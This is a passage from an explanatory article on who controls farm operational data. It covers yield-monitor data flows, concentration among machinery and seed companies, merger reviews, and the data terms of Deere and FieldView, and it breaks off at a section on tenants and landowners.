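# Who controls farm data: agribusiness platforms as an early case for AI governance

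## What is farm operational data, and how does it reach a company's servers?

Operational data means the records a business makes while it works. On a farm, they show what the machines and staff did, where, when and with what result. Precision agriculture uses sensors, satellite positioning and software to vary work and inputs within a field, and its machines record their work as they do it. A planter can sow more thickly on good soil than on poor, a sprayer can open its nozzles only over weeds, and a combine (the machine that cuts and threshes grain) can log how much each part of a field produced.

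Farmers make these records mostly with equipment and software from a few large companies, and the records end up on those companies' servers. Since about 2012, farmers have argued with their providers (the companies that supply the equipment, software or service that collects the data) over who may see and use the records and who should profit from them. Providers now build AI products on the same records, so farming is an early case of a question many other industries face about what a company may do with AI that depends on its customers' data.

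### One harvest pass

As a combine harvests corn, a conveyor inside the machine, called the clean grain elevator, carries the threshed grain upward. At the top, the grain strikes an impact plate, the most widely used sensor for grain flow on combines, according to Nebraska Extension, the state university's advisory service for farmers. The impact produces a voltage, which an electronic unit converts into a number by applying a scaling factor, according to SDSU Extension (2023), the South Dakota counterpart. Another sensor measures the grain's moisture, which can vary a good deal within a single field, and a satellite receiver determines the combine's position.

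None of these instruments measures yield. Nielsen (2020), in *Yield Monitor Calibration*, makes this the "one simple fact" that farmers should understand about the device: it estimates yield, and it does so from other estimates. Leaving moisture aside, the arithmetic is

yield = (grain flow × time) ÷ (distance travelled × header width)

where the header is the cutting unit at the front. Suppose grain flows at 45 pounds a second while a combine with a 30-foot header moves at 4 miles an hour. In one second the machine travels about 5.9 feet and clears 176 square feet, or 0.004 of an acre. A bushel of corn weighs 56 pounds, so 45 pounds is 0.8 of a bushel, and the estimate for that spot comes to about 199 bushels an acre. The software then adjusts for moisture, because wet grain weighs more than dry. An error in the scaling factor carries straight through to every point, which is why extension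 services keep urging farmers to calibrate.

The display in the cab repeats this every second and saves each estimate with its position. Thousands of such points, coloured from low to high, make a yield map.

Yield monitors have been in use in the United States since the mid-1990s, and Nebraska Extension notes that they have not changed a great deal. Where their data goes has changed more. Farmers used to carry it to an office computer on a memory card or thumb drive, but now a modem sends it. On Deere's S7 combine, according to John Deere's on-screen help, ticking one checkbox makes the display send its data every 30 seconds to Operations Center, the company's online system. Without a signal, the display stores the data and sends it later. An add-on unit, John Deere's *JDLink™ M Modem 4G*, takes as little as 15 minutes to install. It streams location, fuel level and idle time, plus agronomic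 records if connected to a compatible display.

Poor mobile coverage used to limit this data transfer, and Deere is removing that limit with a satellite link called *JDLink Boost*. The machine's modem passes data by Wi-Fi to a satellite terminal, which sends it over a satellite network to the internet and the cloud, and from there to Operations Center. Messages to the machine take the same path in reverse. John Deere (2026) announced in February that two of its combine lines could come from the factory with the satellite receiver fitted.

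Data also travels from Deere's servers back to the machine. An operator cannot delete setup files on a connected display. Someone has to delete the information in Operations Center and then synchronise the display. For setup files, at least, the copy on Deere's servers is the authoritative one.

European law now requires Deere to tell customers what data its machines collect. John Deere (2026) reports that this is generally between 50 and 200 measurements per machine, at rates ranging from once a second to one summary every 30 minutes. If every measurement arrived once a second, a ten-hour day would produce between 1.8 and 7.2 million values. The true number must be lower, since some of the data arrives only as summaries. Much of the data concerns the machine more than the crop, such as engine temperature, hydraulic pressure, fuel consumption, roll and pitch, switch positions, and when the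 automation was on. Deere keeps the data in data centres around the world until the customer deletes the account or removes the machine from it.

By evening the farmer can open the yield map on a phone or laptop, and other people may be able to open it too. Deere may share a customer's data with its authorised dealers, so that they can support the customer, unless the customer explicitly restricts them. To shut a dealer out of the machines, the customer has to remove remote service from each machine in turn. The access is useful because a dealer who can read fault codes from the office may save a farmer a day's harvest. A crop adviser sees whatever the farmer chooses to share, and Deere takes no responsibility for what the adviser then does with it. If the finance or lease agreement allows it, John Deere Financial, the company's lending arm, may also go on seeing data about the machine whatever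 the farmer's settings are.

### Raw, aggregated and derived data

Farm data covers all data that originates on a farm, including records of land, livestock and weather. Machine data describes the equipment: its location, engine hours, settings and fault codes. Agronomic data describes the crop and what the farmer did to it, such as the seed variety, fertiliser rate, soil test and yield. Management data covers the business, such as wages, costs and sales contracts. Operational data spans these categories, and a single reading can belong to more than one. Ground speed, for example, helps a mechanic diagnose a fault and is also used to calculate yield. Companies also define the categories differently. Deere classes yield and crop inputs as "operational data" and keeps "machine data" separate. Its customers can see and manage the operational data but can see only some of the machine data.

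For questions of control, it matters more how far the data has travelled from the farm.

Raw data is data as recorded on one farm and still linked to it. The yield map above is raw data in this sense because it describes one identifiable field, even though software calculated every point on it.

Aggregated data combines records from many farms so that nobody can reasonably identify any single one. An example is the average yield across a county, calculated from the records of several hundred combines. Deere reserves the right to combine a customer's anonymised data with data from others, and to share non-personal information with partners in aggregate, statistical form. Removing the farmer's name from a record does not by itself prevent identification. A yield map still has coordinates, and anyone with a map of land ownership could work out whose field it was.

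Derived data consists of the reports, recommendations and predictive models that a company produces by processing raw data. For example, a company might take five years of a farmer's yield maps and return a plan for how much nitrogen to put on each part of the field. Both sides can make a case for owning the plan, because the company's software produced it from the farm's data. In 2014, Climate Corporation, a farm software business, told customers in its licence agreement that the information they provided "remains yours", but further down it declared itself sole owner of "Generated Data". *The ethics of big data in big agriculture* (Carbonell, 2016) called this combination paradoxical. The two clauses are consistent if the first covers raw data and the second covers derived data, but a farmer who read only the first would have missed the company's claim to the derived data.

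### The platforms and how far they reach

Here, a platform is a company's online system that stores farm data and connects farmers with dealers, advisers and other software. *Case Study* (Fonseka, Huneke and colleagues, 2024), which examines farm technology in Ontario, describes such systems as the central hub for a farm's sensors, positioning equipment and machines.

Machinery makers run some of the largest farm data platforms. Deere has Operations Center, and CNH, which makes Case IH and New Holland equipment, has FieldOps. AGCO, which makes Fendt and Massey Ferguson tractors, designed FarmENGAGE for farms that run several brands of machine.

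The other large platforms belong to companies that sell seed and crop chemicals. Bayer acquired Climate FieldView when it bought Monsanto in 2018. Corteva, the successor to DuPont's seed business, has sold farm software under the name Granular. Syngenta has AgriEdge and a newer family of tools called Cropwise. BASF sells digital tools under the name xarvio.

Seed companies don't build combines, so they have to get data from other companies' machines, either through a device that plugs into the cab or through a link to the machinery maker's platform. Bayer and Deere extended such a link for the 2026 season. US farmers can now send scripts (files that set what a machine applies and where) from Bayer's FieldView to Deere's Operations Center as work plans, which Bayer says used to involve thumb drives. The link saves work, but it makes Bayer rely on Deere's system for part of its own service.

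The USDA National Agricultural Statistics Service's *Technology Use (Farm Computer Usage and Ownership)* (2025) reports that 22% of US farms used precision agriculture in 2025, down from 27% in 2023. The agency does not explain the decline. The share depends on the survey's broad definitions. Precision agriculture includes robotic milking and electronic livestock tags as well as yield monitors, and a farm is any place that sells, or normally would sell, $1,000 of products a year. Many of these places have no use for a connected combine. The share is much higher in the grain states, at 42% in Iowa and 50% in North Dakota, compared with 4% in West Virginia.

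The use of precision agriculture depends heavily on farm size. In 2023, 70% of large crop farms used automatic steering and 68% used yield monitors, yield maps and soil maps, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Precision agriculture use increases with farm size and varies widely by technology*. Among small farms (gross cash income under $350,000), the shares were 9% and 13%, AgriNews (2025) reported from the same survey. Large farms each work far more land, so the share of crops with a digital record must be well above 22%.

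The companies prefer to measure the use of their platforms in acres. In August 2026 Deanna Kovar, a division president at Deere, told analysts that Operations Center had more than 520 million "engaged acres" and nearly 1.2 million connected machines, according to AgNavigator's *John Deere’s Q3 2026 results* (2026). These are Deere's own worldwide figures, and the definition of "engaged" is generous. John Deere's *2025 Business Impact Report* (2026) counts an acre as engaged if the system documented at least one pass over it in the past twelve months, so a farmer who logs the harvest and never opens the software again still adds every acre to the total. "Highly engaged" acres, where the farmer documents several steps of production and uses the digital tools for several activities, are a better sign of real use. Deere had 190 million of these in August 2026, up from 147 million in fiscal 2025.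 It wants 600 million engaged acres by 2030, half of them highly engaged.

The looser number may be more relevant to the question of control, though, because a single documented pass is enough to put a field's record on Deere's servers, whether or not the farmer gets anything out of it.

### How the dispute began

Monsanto, then the best-known seller of genetically modified seed, bought Precision Planting, a maker of planter parts and monitors, in 2012. The next year it paid $930 million for Climate Corporation, a weather data and insurance start-up. Monsanto's chief technology officer, Robb Fraley, said he could see the company becoming an information technology business within five or ten years. Monsanto already sold farmers seed on strict terms, and it was about to learn in detail how that seed performed in each field.

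Farmers worried that a company with live harvest data from enough combines could forecast the crop before the rest of the market and trade on the forecast. They also worried that a seed dealer who knew a farm's yields would know what the farm could afford to pay. Carbonell goes further and describes tractor sensors as "monitoring or dictating every decision the farmer makes". That overstates what an impact plate and a satellite receiver can do, but the worry about unequal knowledge did not depend on sensors dictating decisions.

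In January 2014 the American Farm Bureau Federation, the country's largest farm organisation, adopted a policy calling for more transparency and more control for farmers. Its officials met with several data companies that spring, and by June companies were changing their contracts. *Despite concessions to U.S. farmers, Big Data giants still in control* (Plume, 2014), a Reuters report, describes the new terms. Deere had dropped a clause that let it use data from its machine-monitoring service for unspecified "business purposes", but a separate policy document still allowed it to use all the data as it saw fit after removing personally identifying information. Climate Corporation promised not to use farmers' data to speculate on commodity prices, and to ask for explicit consent before using the data for anything beyond improving its own products. CNH wrote into its agreements that farmers own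 their agronomic data.

Billy Tiller, a farmer and a founding member of a data cooperative, was not impressed. He told Reuters that the companies were still after "what they really want and that's to get the data for free." The companies plainly had a financial motive. Monsanto had talked of a $20 billion market, DuPont's seed business expected $500 million in annual sales, and the companies said they had no plans to pay farmers for data.

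The Farm Bureau surveyed farmers that October, a month before it and the companies agreed on a set of voluntary principles. It was a party to the dispute, so its numbers call for some caution, but the majorities are large enough to make them useful. Nearly 76% of respondents worried that others would use their information to speculate on commodities without their consent, and 77.5% feared that regulators and other officials might obtain it. More than 81% believed that they still owned their data, and more than 82% had no idea what the companies meant to do with it.

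## How concentrated are the companies that collect it?

A farmer who dislikes one company's data terms can in principle buy from another, but the choice is limited because few companies sell the machines and seed. How few depends on what one counts, and the published figures measure sales of equipment and seed, not data holdings.

### Machines

Deere accounts for 34.9% of all US agricultural machinery, according to Farm Action's *Agricultural Equipment Sector Update* (2026), a July report from a non-profit that campaigns against corporate concentration. CNH has 11.4%, Stanley Black & Decker 6.9%, and AGCO between 2.5% and 5%. Farm Action took these numbers from IBISWorld, a market research firm. Because IBISWorld's category includes garden tractors, the numbers are a poor guide to how much choice a combine buyer has.

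Farm Action takes its market shares for combines and large tractors from figures that a trade magazine published in August 2018. Deere had 60% of the combine market, CNH 30% and AGCO 7%, so the three largest companies together had 97%. In large tractors, their shares were 53%, 35% and 7%, or 95% together. The lower 2026 figures describe different markets, so they don't show that the industry became less concentrated over those eight years.

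The measure that US merger authorities use, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, shows how much the choice of market matters. It adds up the squares of all the sellers' percentage shares, so that one large company counts for more than several small ones. For combines in 2018,

60² + 30² + 7² = 4,549

and for large tractors the sum is 4,083. The authorities' 2023 guidelines treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. In the wide 2026 category, the four companies that Farm Action names contribute only about 1,400, and the other sellers would add little if they are all small. Deere can therefore look like half of a near-duopoly or like the leader of a moderately concentrated industry, depending on whether garden tractors count.

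Deere's share is lower worldwide. *Top 10 Agribusiness Giants* (2026), by ETC Group, another campaigning organisation, puts it at 19% of farm machinery sales in 2024, compared with 10% for Kubota, 8% for CNH and 7% for AGCO.

### Seed and pesticides

*Concentration and Competition in U.S. Agribusiness*, a US Department of Agriculture (USDA) report by MacDonald, Dong and Fuglie (2023), estimates that two companies, Corteva and Bayer, held 72% of the US corn seed market and 66% of the soybean seed market in 2018–20. Government agencies generally do not collect seed companies' sales, so the economists took each company's 2016–17 share from a farm magazine and added together the shares of companies that had since merged. The estimate therefore does not account for any customers the merged companies later lost. The figures for cotton are more reliable because the USDA used to count the planted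 area by variety, but it has stopped doing so.

| Market | Period | Largest companies | Three-firm share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US agricultural machinery | 2026 | Deere 34.9%, CNH 11.4%, Stanley Black & Decker 6.9% | 53.2% | Farm Action |
| Large tractors | 2018 | Deere 53%, CNH 35%, AGCO 7% | 95% | Farm Action |
| Combines | 2018 | Deere 60%, CNH 30%, AGCO 7% | 97% | Farm Action |
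| US corn seed | 2018–20 (estimate) | Corteva 38.3%, Bayer 33.3%, AgReliant 6.8% | 78.4% | MacDonald and colleagues |
| US soybean seed | 2018–20 (estimate) | Corteva 37.7%, Bayer 28.2%, Syngenta 9.2% | 75.1% | MacDonald and colleagues |
| US cotton seed | 2018–20 (planted area) | Bayer 38.4%, Americot 27.2%, Corteva 17.5% | 83.1% | MacDonald and colleagues |

The data are good enough to show a trend in concentration for seed but not for machinery. The leading five companies' share of US corn seed sales rose from 59.5% in 2000–03 to 83.9% in 2016–17.

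A high market share does not prove that a company can overcharge. MacDonald and colleagues write that the relationship between concentration and market power "is not tight", since a company can also grow large by selling a better product. Seed prices, for example, rose 463% between 1990 and 2020 for crops that farmers grow mostly from genetically modified seed, while the prices of the crops themselves rose 56%. *Expanded Intellectual Property Protections for Crop Seeds Increase Innovation and Market Power* (Fuglie and MacDonald, 2023) attributes the rise partly to the companies' market power and partly to seed that yields more and needs less insecticide.

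Estimates for pesticides are global and much rougher. The four largest companies' share rose from 28.5% in 1994 to 53% in 2009, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Rising Concentration in Agricultural Input Industries Influences New Farm Technologies* (2012). Later estimates vary. Heinrich Böll Stiftung's *Corporations* gives about 70% for 2018, GRAIN's *Top 10 agribusiness giants* (2025) gives 61%, and ETC Group gives 56% for 2024. These figures are weak evidence of a decline, because such estimates divide companies' sales by a rough estimate of the size of the world market. OECD's *Concentration in Seed Markets* warns that the same method has several shortcomings when applied to seed. All three later estimates still put the four largest companies' share above half, and the same four (Bayer, Corteva, Syngenta and BASF) lead in seed.

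### From machines and seed to data

Combine makers supply the sensors that record the harvest, the display that stores the data and, on connected machines, the modem that sends it. The maker chooses where the modem sends data by default, so competing platforms need another way to get the same records. A company with 60% of combine sales therefore starts with a large advantage in collecting harvest data, regardless of how good its software is.

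The advantage amounts to less than a 60% share of the data because many older combines have no modem, some farmers leave data sharing off, and many use machines from several manufacturers.

Dealers add to this concentration. Farm Action reports that since the early 2000s, the large manufacturers have pressed their dealers to merge with one another and to sell only one manufacturer's products. The dealer often sets up the farmer's connection to the platform and later uses it to read the machine's fault codes. A dealer who sells only Deere equipment has little reason to recommend another company's platform, and a farmer who wants a different dealer may have to drive a long way.

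It is harder to say how far the dealers have consolidated. Farm Action counts 214 large dealerships in 2022 and 205 in 2025, and calls this "clear evidence of increasing concentration". But a fall of nine in three years is weak evidence, because it could mean either that large dealers bought one another or that a few of them shrank. Competition authorities also take an interest in manufacturers' relationships with dealers. In December 2025, Poland's competition authority fined CNH's Polish subsidiary €57 million over its sales practices and dealings with dealers, though the courts may still overturn the decision.

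Seed companies have no machines in the field, so they collect data through the products they sell. They can offer a platform with the seed, or make a rebate depend on using the platform. According to ETC Group, the companies use this data to sell farmers more seed and chemicals. They have an incentive to do so, since a company that earns its money from pesticides gains more from a farmer's spraying records than a software firm does.

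### What the machinery makers bought

The machinery makers have also been buying technology companies. Deere acquired Sentera in 2025 for its sensors and aerial imagery, which let Deere observe crops between machine passes. It has also bought GUSS Automation, which makes autonomous equipment, and agreed in December 2025 to buy Tenna, whose software tracks fleets of machines.

CNH bought Raven Industries for automation and precision agriculture. In 2023 it also bought Augmenta, a machine vision company, for $110 million, and Hemisphere GNSS, which makes satellite positioning equipment, for $175 million. CNH now owns technology for the positioning, vision and automation that a combine needs.

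In April 2024 AGCO paid Trimble, a long-standing supplier of satellite guidance to farmers, $1.95 billion for an 85% stake in a joint venture between the two companies. AGCO had only 7% of combines and large tractors in the 2018 figures, so it had more to gain than Deere from equipment that farmers can fit to other makers' machines.

Farm Action says these purchases show growing control "across the digital stack of modern farming, from field data to machine operation". That fairly describes where the companies are heading, but they mostly bought technology for making and using farm records, such as cameras, positioning and automation, rather than large stores of existing records. Competition suffered more from the loss of suppliers independent of tractor makers. Farmers who wanted precision equipment from a company that didn't sell tractors could previously go to Raven or Trimble's farm business.

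On 1 September 2026, Deere introduced JD, an AI assistant in Operations Center that answers farmers' questions about their fuel use, yields and machine performance. In *John Deere dominates farm machinery*, Cross (2026) asks whether Deere's position will strengthen further if farmers depend on it for the tools that interpret their data as well as for equipment.

### How merger control treated data

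Competition authorities have had two good opportunities to consider farm data as a source of market power. In November 2015 Deere agreed to buy Precision Planting from Monsanto, and in August 2016 the US government sued to block the deal. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Sues to Block Deere’s Acquisition of Precision Planting*, the two businesses had at least 86% of the US market for high-speed planting systems, which let farmers plant accurately at up to twice the usual speed. They had launched rival systems in 2014 and undercut each other since.

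Global AgInvesting (2016) reported that the deal would also have given certain Deere machines an exclusive, nearly real-time connection to Monsanto's Climate FieldView platform, the first such connection between Deere's equipment and an outside company. The connection would have tied the leading combine maker to the platform of the world's largest seed supplier, and in hindsight it was arguably the more consequential part of the agreement. The department did not mention it when announcing the suit.

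Deere and Monsanto abandoned the deal before the trial set for June 2017, as the department announced in *Deere Abandons Proposed Acquisition of Precision Planting from Monsanto*. Monsanto sold Precision Planting to AGCO later that year. The suit kept two makers of fast planters in competition, but it did not settle any questions about data. Companies can connect their platforms by contract without an acquisition, as Deere and Bayer, which now owns FieldView, have done.

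Data received more attention when Bayer set out to buy Monsanto for $66 billion. In 2017 the European Commission said it would examine whether the merged company could shut out competitors by bundling seed and pesticides, "notably with the advent of digital agriculture", EUbusiness reported. Bayer had recently launched a digital farming service called Xarvio, and Monsanto was about to bring FieldView to Europe.

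The Commission approved the merger with conditions in March 2018. It found that the merger would remove potential competition in Europe between Xarvio and FieldView, which it called "the leading platform worldwide" (EUbusiness, *Bayer*, 2018). It therefore required Bayer to license a copy of its digital products, including those still in development, to BASF. Its investigation did not confirm the concern about bundling.

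A month later, the remedy was strengthened so that Bayer would sell the digital business to BASF outright and keep only a licence to certain applications, according to Reuters. The pressure seems to have come at least partly from US regulators, since Precision Farming Dealer cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that US approval depended on further digital sales.

The U.S. Department of Justice reasoned differently. Its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2018) identified 17 product markets that the merger would harm, all of them in seeds and traits, herbicides, seed treatments or vegetable seeds, and none in digital farming. Digital tools mattered to the department because Bayer and Monsanto were competing to sell packages of seed and chemicals supported by such tools, and BASF could not replace Bayer as a competitor without them. The department therefore listed Bayer's "nascent" digital agriculture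 business among the complementary assets that BASF needed in *Justice Department Secures Largest Negotiated Merger Divestiture Ever*.

BASF bought that business together with Bayer's vegetable seeds and other assets for €1.7 billion, according to Business Chief's *Bayer sells more crop science businesses to BASF for €1.7bn*. BASF still sells digital tools under the xarvio name, so the remedy worked in the sense that a competitor survived, but it was a small one. Precision Farming Dealer noted in 2018 that Bayer's digital brands had attracted "little if any attention in North America". The authorities let Bayer acquire the leading platform, along with its farm records.

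Critics had wanted regulators to examine the combination of data, seed and chemicals. Third World Network argued that Bayer could use a platform joining all three to promote one product through sales of another, charge different farmers different prices, and keep newcomers out. The Commission's finding on bundling counts against part of this argument. But that finding concerned bundles of seed and pesticides, and the Commission reached it before FieldView had launched in Europe, so there was no European conduct to examine.

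In August 2026, Stephen Vaden, a senior USDA official, said that federal investigations into fertiliser, seed, crop chemical and farm equipment companies could soon lead to enforcement, according to Hutch Post's *Investigations into Ag input industry could lead to action* (2026). He spoke about farmers' costs and competition, and named no companies.

### Have the old leaders won the platforms too?

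*Exploring Digital Platforms in Agriculture* (Sauvagerd, Mayer and Hartmann, 2025) argues that platforms have strengthened the few companies that already led in farm machines, seed and chemicals, whereas in other industries, such as taxis and hotels, platforms have often upset the established companies. The paper calls this "oligopolistic platformization". The leading farm companies build the platforms themselves, using cloud computing and AI from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. They turn farm work into data, decide which data to share and with whom, and make money from what they learn, and each step gives them some control that a newcomer lacks.

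The University of Bonn's *Improved Efficiency and Resource Conservation—But Greater Dependence Too?* (2025), a summary of the research behind this argument, also reports that the machinery makers' platforms work only to a limited extent with competitors' products, so data gets stuck in separate systems. It finds that most of the data businesses don't make a profit, and that the companies fund them from their established businesses to hold market share in the long run.

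Considerable evidence counts against the thesis that farm data collection is concentrated. Farmers have more platforms to choose from than makes of combine. Friends of the Earth Europe (2025) complains that every major agricultural company now has a platform, but this also means that those companies compete. *Digitalization and Platforms in Agriculture* (Kenney, Serhan and Trystram, 2020) found that start-ups, farmers' cooperatives such as InVivo in France, mixed consortia and the internet giants were building platforms too. Every type of owner, including the big agribusinesses, had trouble getting farmers to take part. Farmers wanted to know what they would get for their data, and the owners could not give them a clear answer.

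However, the number of platforms overstates how much they compete. BASF has worked with Deere on precision farming, and Bayer depends on its link to Deere's Operations Center. Deere's combines also come with its platform, so farmers who own one don't choose among platforms on equal terms.

Free accounts also work both against and for concentration. They let a farmer try a second platform at no cost, which ought to weaken the first one's hold. But a company that sells tractors or herbicides can use that income to give software away for years, and an independent software firm cannot. The losses that the Bonn researchers found fit their thesis well, but they fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that the companies overestimated what farm data was worth and have not yet admitted it.

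Also, most US farms do not use precision agriculture, and little more than a third of Deere's engaged acres count as highly engaged. It is hard to describe farmers who barely use the software as dependent on it.

So the thesis is well supported on who owns the main platforms, but less so on how locked in farmers are. Each company's share of farm data would help settle the matter, but Farm Action and ETC Group, which both warn about corporate control of data, give shares only for machinery and other products. Acres are a poor substitute because if a farmer logs a field in both Operations Center and FieldView, each company can count the whole field.

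## Who owns farm data under the contracts farmers sign?

The owner of a combine has a legal right to keep everyone else from using it, but before 2026, US law gave farmers no comparable right over the data the combine recorded. Copyright, privacy law and trade secret law each protect something similar, but none applies well to a yield map.

Copyright covers what people create, not facts, so neither the farmer nor the combine's maker can hold copyright in the fact that one spot in a field yielded 199 bushels an acre. According to Glacier FarmMedia's *Who owns farm data?*, Minnesota lawyer Bill Oemichen told farmers in Edmonton in 2025 that copyright does not cover farm data in Canada or the United States unless somebody manipulates it, for example with an algorithm or a statistical analysis. Companies do most of this processing, so copyright is more likely to protect their derived data than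 the farmer's raw data.

Privacy law protects data about people, but most farm data describes fields and machines. Janzen (2017), a farm lawyer, explained in *The Future of Farming*, testimony to a US congressional subcommittee, that state laws against the misuse of personal information cover details such as names, addresses and phone numbers. Congress had given special protection to medical records but not to farm records. Several states have since given their residents wider rights over personal data, but a farmer relying on them would still have to show that a record of grain or soil counts as personal.

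Trade secret law looks more promising, because it protects commercially valuable information even if producing it took no creativity. But the holder has to take reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and a farmer who has uploaded yield maps to a platform that dealers and suppliers can also use may struggle to show they did so. Janzen thought farm data might qualify, depending on how courts interpreted the statutes. A promise of confidentiality from the company would strengthen the farmer's claim, but the contract may not include one.

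So the contract decides most of the matter, and the company writes it. Farmers generally accept the terms or do without the service.

### Owning data and controlling it

OECD's *Issues around data governance in the digital transformation of agriculture* (2020) found apparent agreement among farmers, governments and companies that farmers "own" the data from their farms, but no legal right that matched the word. It called ownership clauses relatively weak protection, because a contract's other terms determine what happens to the data once it leaves the farm.

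Ownership protects data poorly because data is easy to copy. Unlike a stolen tractor, a yield map that a company has copied is still in the farmer's hands, and the farmer may never notice. A farmer can therefore own every record from the farm and have no say over the copies. Control means deciding who sees the data and what they do with it, and being able to enforce those decisions.

John Deere describes farmers' rights over their data in terms of control rather than ownership. Ag Data Transparent, the non-profit that certifies providers' farm data contracts, asked whether Deere's agreements addressed ownership of a farmer's data after transfer. The company answered no, explaining that different circumstances can make ownership "complicated and unclear", so it considered control the most important issue. The answer is undated, but Deere's position seems not to have changed. Its current data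 statement, updated in April, begins with the heading "You control your business data" and makes no claim about who owns it (John Deere, 2026).

Bayer's subsidiary Climate LLC runs the FieldView platform in the United States. According to *Climate LLC*, which contains the company's answers to questions from the certifier Ag Data Transparent, section 4.1 of the US terms makes farmers the owners of all farm data they provide. Under section 4.3, farmers then give Climate a licence to use, reproduce and modify the data and to prepare "derivative works" from it. The licence covers running the service as well as Climate's internal operations and its research and development.

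Oemichen told the Edmonton farmers that by clicking "consent" they had let Bayer use all their on-farm data, including for machine learning. Antoine Bernet, who heads Bayer's crop science business in Canada, disputed this, citing the company's privacy standards and certification. The licence's wording supports Oemichen's account of how much Bayer may do with the data. It doesn't show that Bayer singles out individual farmers or fails to anonymise their data, and Oemichen claimed neither.

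FieldView customers formally own the data, while Deere customers only control it, but the other contract terms make this difference much smaller.

### Who may see the data

Deere's customers can choose which dealers and outside companies see their data. They have less choice about Deere itself. Deere may share the data with its affiliates and with suppliers who help provide the service, under contractual restrictions. It may also disclose data to comply with court orders and regulations or to protect its rights, and may transfer it if it sells part of the business.

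Deere notes at the end of the data statement that a farmer's loan or lease agreement with John Deere Financial, its lending arm, can override the farmer's settings. The agreement may let the lender see the machine's location, maintenance, operation and condition for the full term, and even restore access that the farmer has switched off. A lender has an interest in knowing where its collateral is and whether anyone is maintaining it. The note covers machine data, not yields, but it means that a farmer can't tell from the platform's settings alone who has access.

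FieldView's terms also allow Climate LLC to share information about a farmer with its parent company, Bayer, and with dealers and distributors so that they can tell the farmer about products (*Privacy Statement*, 2023). Climate LLC's *Privacy Statement FAQ* is more restrictive about farm data in particular: Climate, its affiliates and their service providers have access, but a dealer or agronomist sees it only if the farmer shares it.

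The inclusion of affiliates seems to conflict with what Bayer told the OECD in 2019, which was that Climate never shared an individual grower's data with affiliates or third parties without the grower's permission, unless the law required it. Bayer may have loosened the policy since then, or it may count a farmer's acceptance of the terms as permission. The second explanation would make the two statements consistent, but it would also make the 2019 assurance much weaker than it sounds.

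Bayer's *Terms of Service* (2022), the Australian version of the FieldView contract, warns that other users who receive a farmer's information may be able to pass it to outside companies without asking the farmer again. A company linked to the farmer's account can download its own copy of the data, and revoking the company's access later doesn't remove that copy.

### What the companies may do with it

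Deere uses customers' data to provide services, develop products, manage warranties, and diagnose or predict faults. It may target marketing based on a customer's activity, interests and location, subject to privacy law and the customer's preferences. It may also use the data in routine reports to industry associations, including reports on market share.

Deere applies a stricter rule to prescriptions (scripts for seed or fertiliser rates), notes, photographs and similar files than to other data, using them only to support the customer and to meet legal requirements. This limit matters because much of an agronomist's judgement goes into a prescription.

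Climate's list of purposes covers more of its parent company's business. Climate may use farm information for marketing and to compare how products perform, decide which products to develop, and plan their production and distribution. Its policy still includes its 2014 promise not to speculate on commodities, though it allows Climate to hedge the risks in its own seed and commodity production.

Climate also promises not to use a farmer's "personal data" to price seed, except to offer discounts. This addresses farmers' old fear of seed dealers who know their yields. But elsewhere the statement distinguishes "personal data" from "farm information", and it generally defines personal data as information that can uniquely identify an individual. A yield map stored under a farmer's name might meet that definition, or it might count only as farm information. The promise would be stronger if it mentioned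 yields. The exception for discounts also leaves room for Climate to charge farmers different prices, because those who aren't offered a discount pay more than those who are.

### What a departing farmer can take or delete

Deere lets customers download files from Operations Center or copy data to other software through application programming interfaces (APIs), but customers can't export everything Deere collects. European law entitles customers to certain data from their machines, and Deere has a separate form for requesting data the APIs don't supply.

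Climate tells FieldView customers that they can extract their data at any time and send it to another provider. On written request, it will also return all the information a customer provided, in its original format.

Neither company offers complete deletion. Deere promises "every reasonable effort" to honour a deletion request but may keep some basic information for its records. A customer who deletes data may lose the service. When a contract expires, Deere may delete data at its discretion, so a farmer who leaves without exporting the data first may lose it.

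When a farmer asks Climate to delete an account, the company removes the details that directly identify the farmer. It may keep some information about the farm operation for legal and operational purposes. For research, it may also keep data that it has aggregated, anonymised or put through some other process that "reduces our ability" to attribute it to the farmer. Reducing that ability is a weaker standard than Climate's own definition of aggregated and anonymised information, which requires that a person using reasonable skills not be able to identify the customer.

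In practice, companies do not delete data they have already pooled. Farm Credit Canada, a state-owned lender, is unusually direct about this, telling the same certifier that it will return and delete a customer's original data but cannot delete anonymised data already in its analytics warehouse.

### Aggregated and derived data

Deere's statement offers customers no way to keep their anonymised data out of its combined data sets. Ag Data Transparent asks companies whether users can opt out of pooled data sets that other users can see, and Climate answered no. A farmer can keep data out of the pool by storing it locally and never uploading it. Climate's FieldView still collects and displays the data, but some features require an upload.

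Climate owns the aggregated data and also what FieldView derives from an individual farm. Section 4.2 of the Australian terms gives the company ownership of "Climate Generated Works", which include analyses, estimates, prescriptions and recommendations, whether or not they relate to the customer's own farm data. The farmer gets a licence to use these works in their business and can share them with an agronomist through the platform, but needs written consent to copy or distribute them in any other way.

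Suppose an Australian farmer uses FieldView for five years, receives a nitrogen plan based on the yield maps, and then closes the account. The farmer owns the yield maps, but the company owns the plan, and closing the account ends the agreement that licensed it to the farmer. A survival clause preserves the rights the farmer granted to the company, but no clause expressly preserves the farmer's licence to use the plan. Bayer seems unlikely to sue a farmer for spreading nitrogen according to an old plan. The terms could matter more if the farmer wanted to give the plan to a competing software company, because they also forbid using FieldView's services to develop or improve a competing product.

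Deere's data statement doesn't specify who owns reports or models made from customers' data. Customers gain little from this omission because Deere holds the models.

### What Deere changed in 2014

According to Plume, Deere dropped "business purposes" from its telematics contracts in 2014 and limited itself to using data "as needed to provide telematic services". But in a contract dated 3 June 2014, for customers outside the European Union and several other countries, John Deere (2014) still reserved the right to use the data for its business purposes. Deere either introduced the new wording in the following weeks or gave it to some customers later than others.

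Under the old permission in the June contract, Deere could use the data to improve its products, identify new ways people used its equipment, and offer the customer other products, and the list was expressly incomplete. A customer could ask Deere to block a particular dealer's access to the data, but could block Deere's own access only by canceling every telematics contract with the company. Even then, Deere kept its access to the data it had already collected.

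Deere's 2026 statement again includes product development and marketing among its uses. It is far easier to read than the June 2014 contract, and it gives customers a say over marketing. But it still offers no setting that stops Deere itself from accessing a connected customer's data.

The telematics connection on a Deere machine is on by default, and a buyer who wants it deactivated has to contact Deere's support line or the dealer, according to *Your Trust*, the data policy of the Deere dealer Greenvalley Equipment. Greenvalley applies this policy in addition to Deere's. It warns customers that it may be unable to diagnose or service their machines remotely if they deny it access to their data.

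### Tenants and landowners

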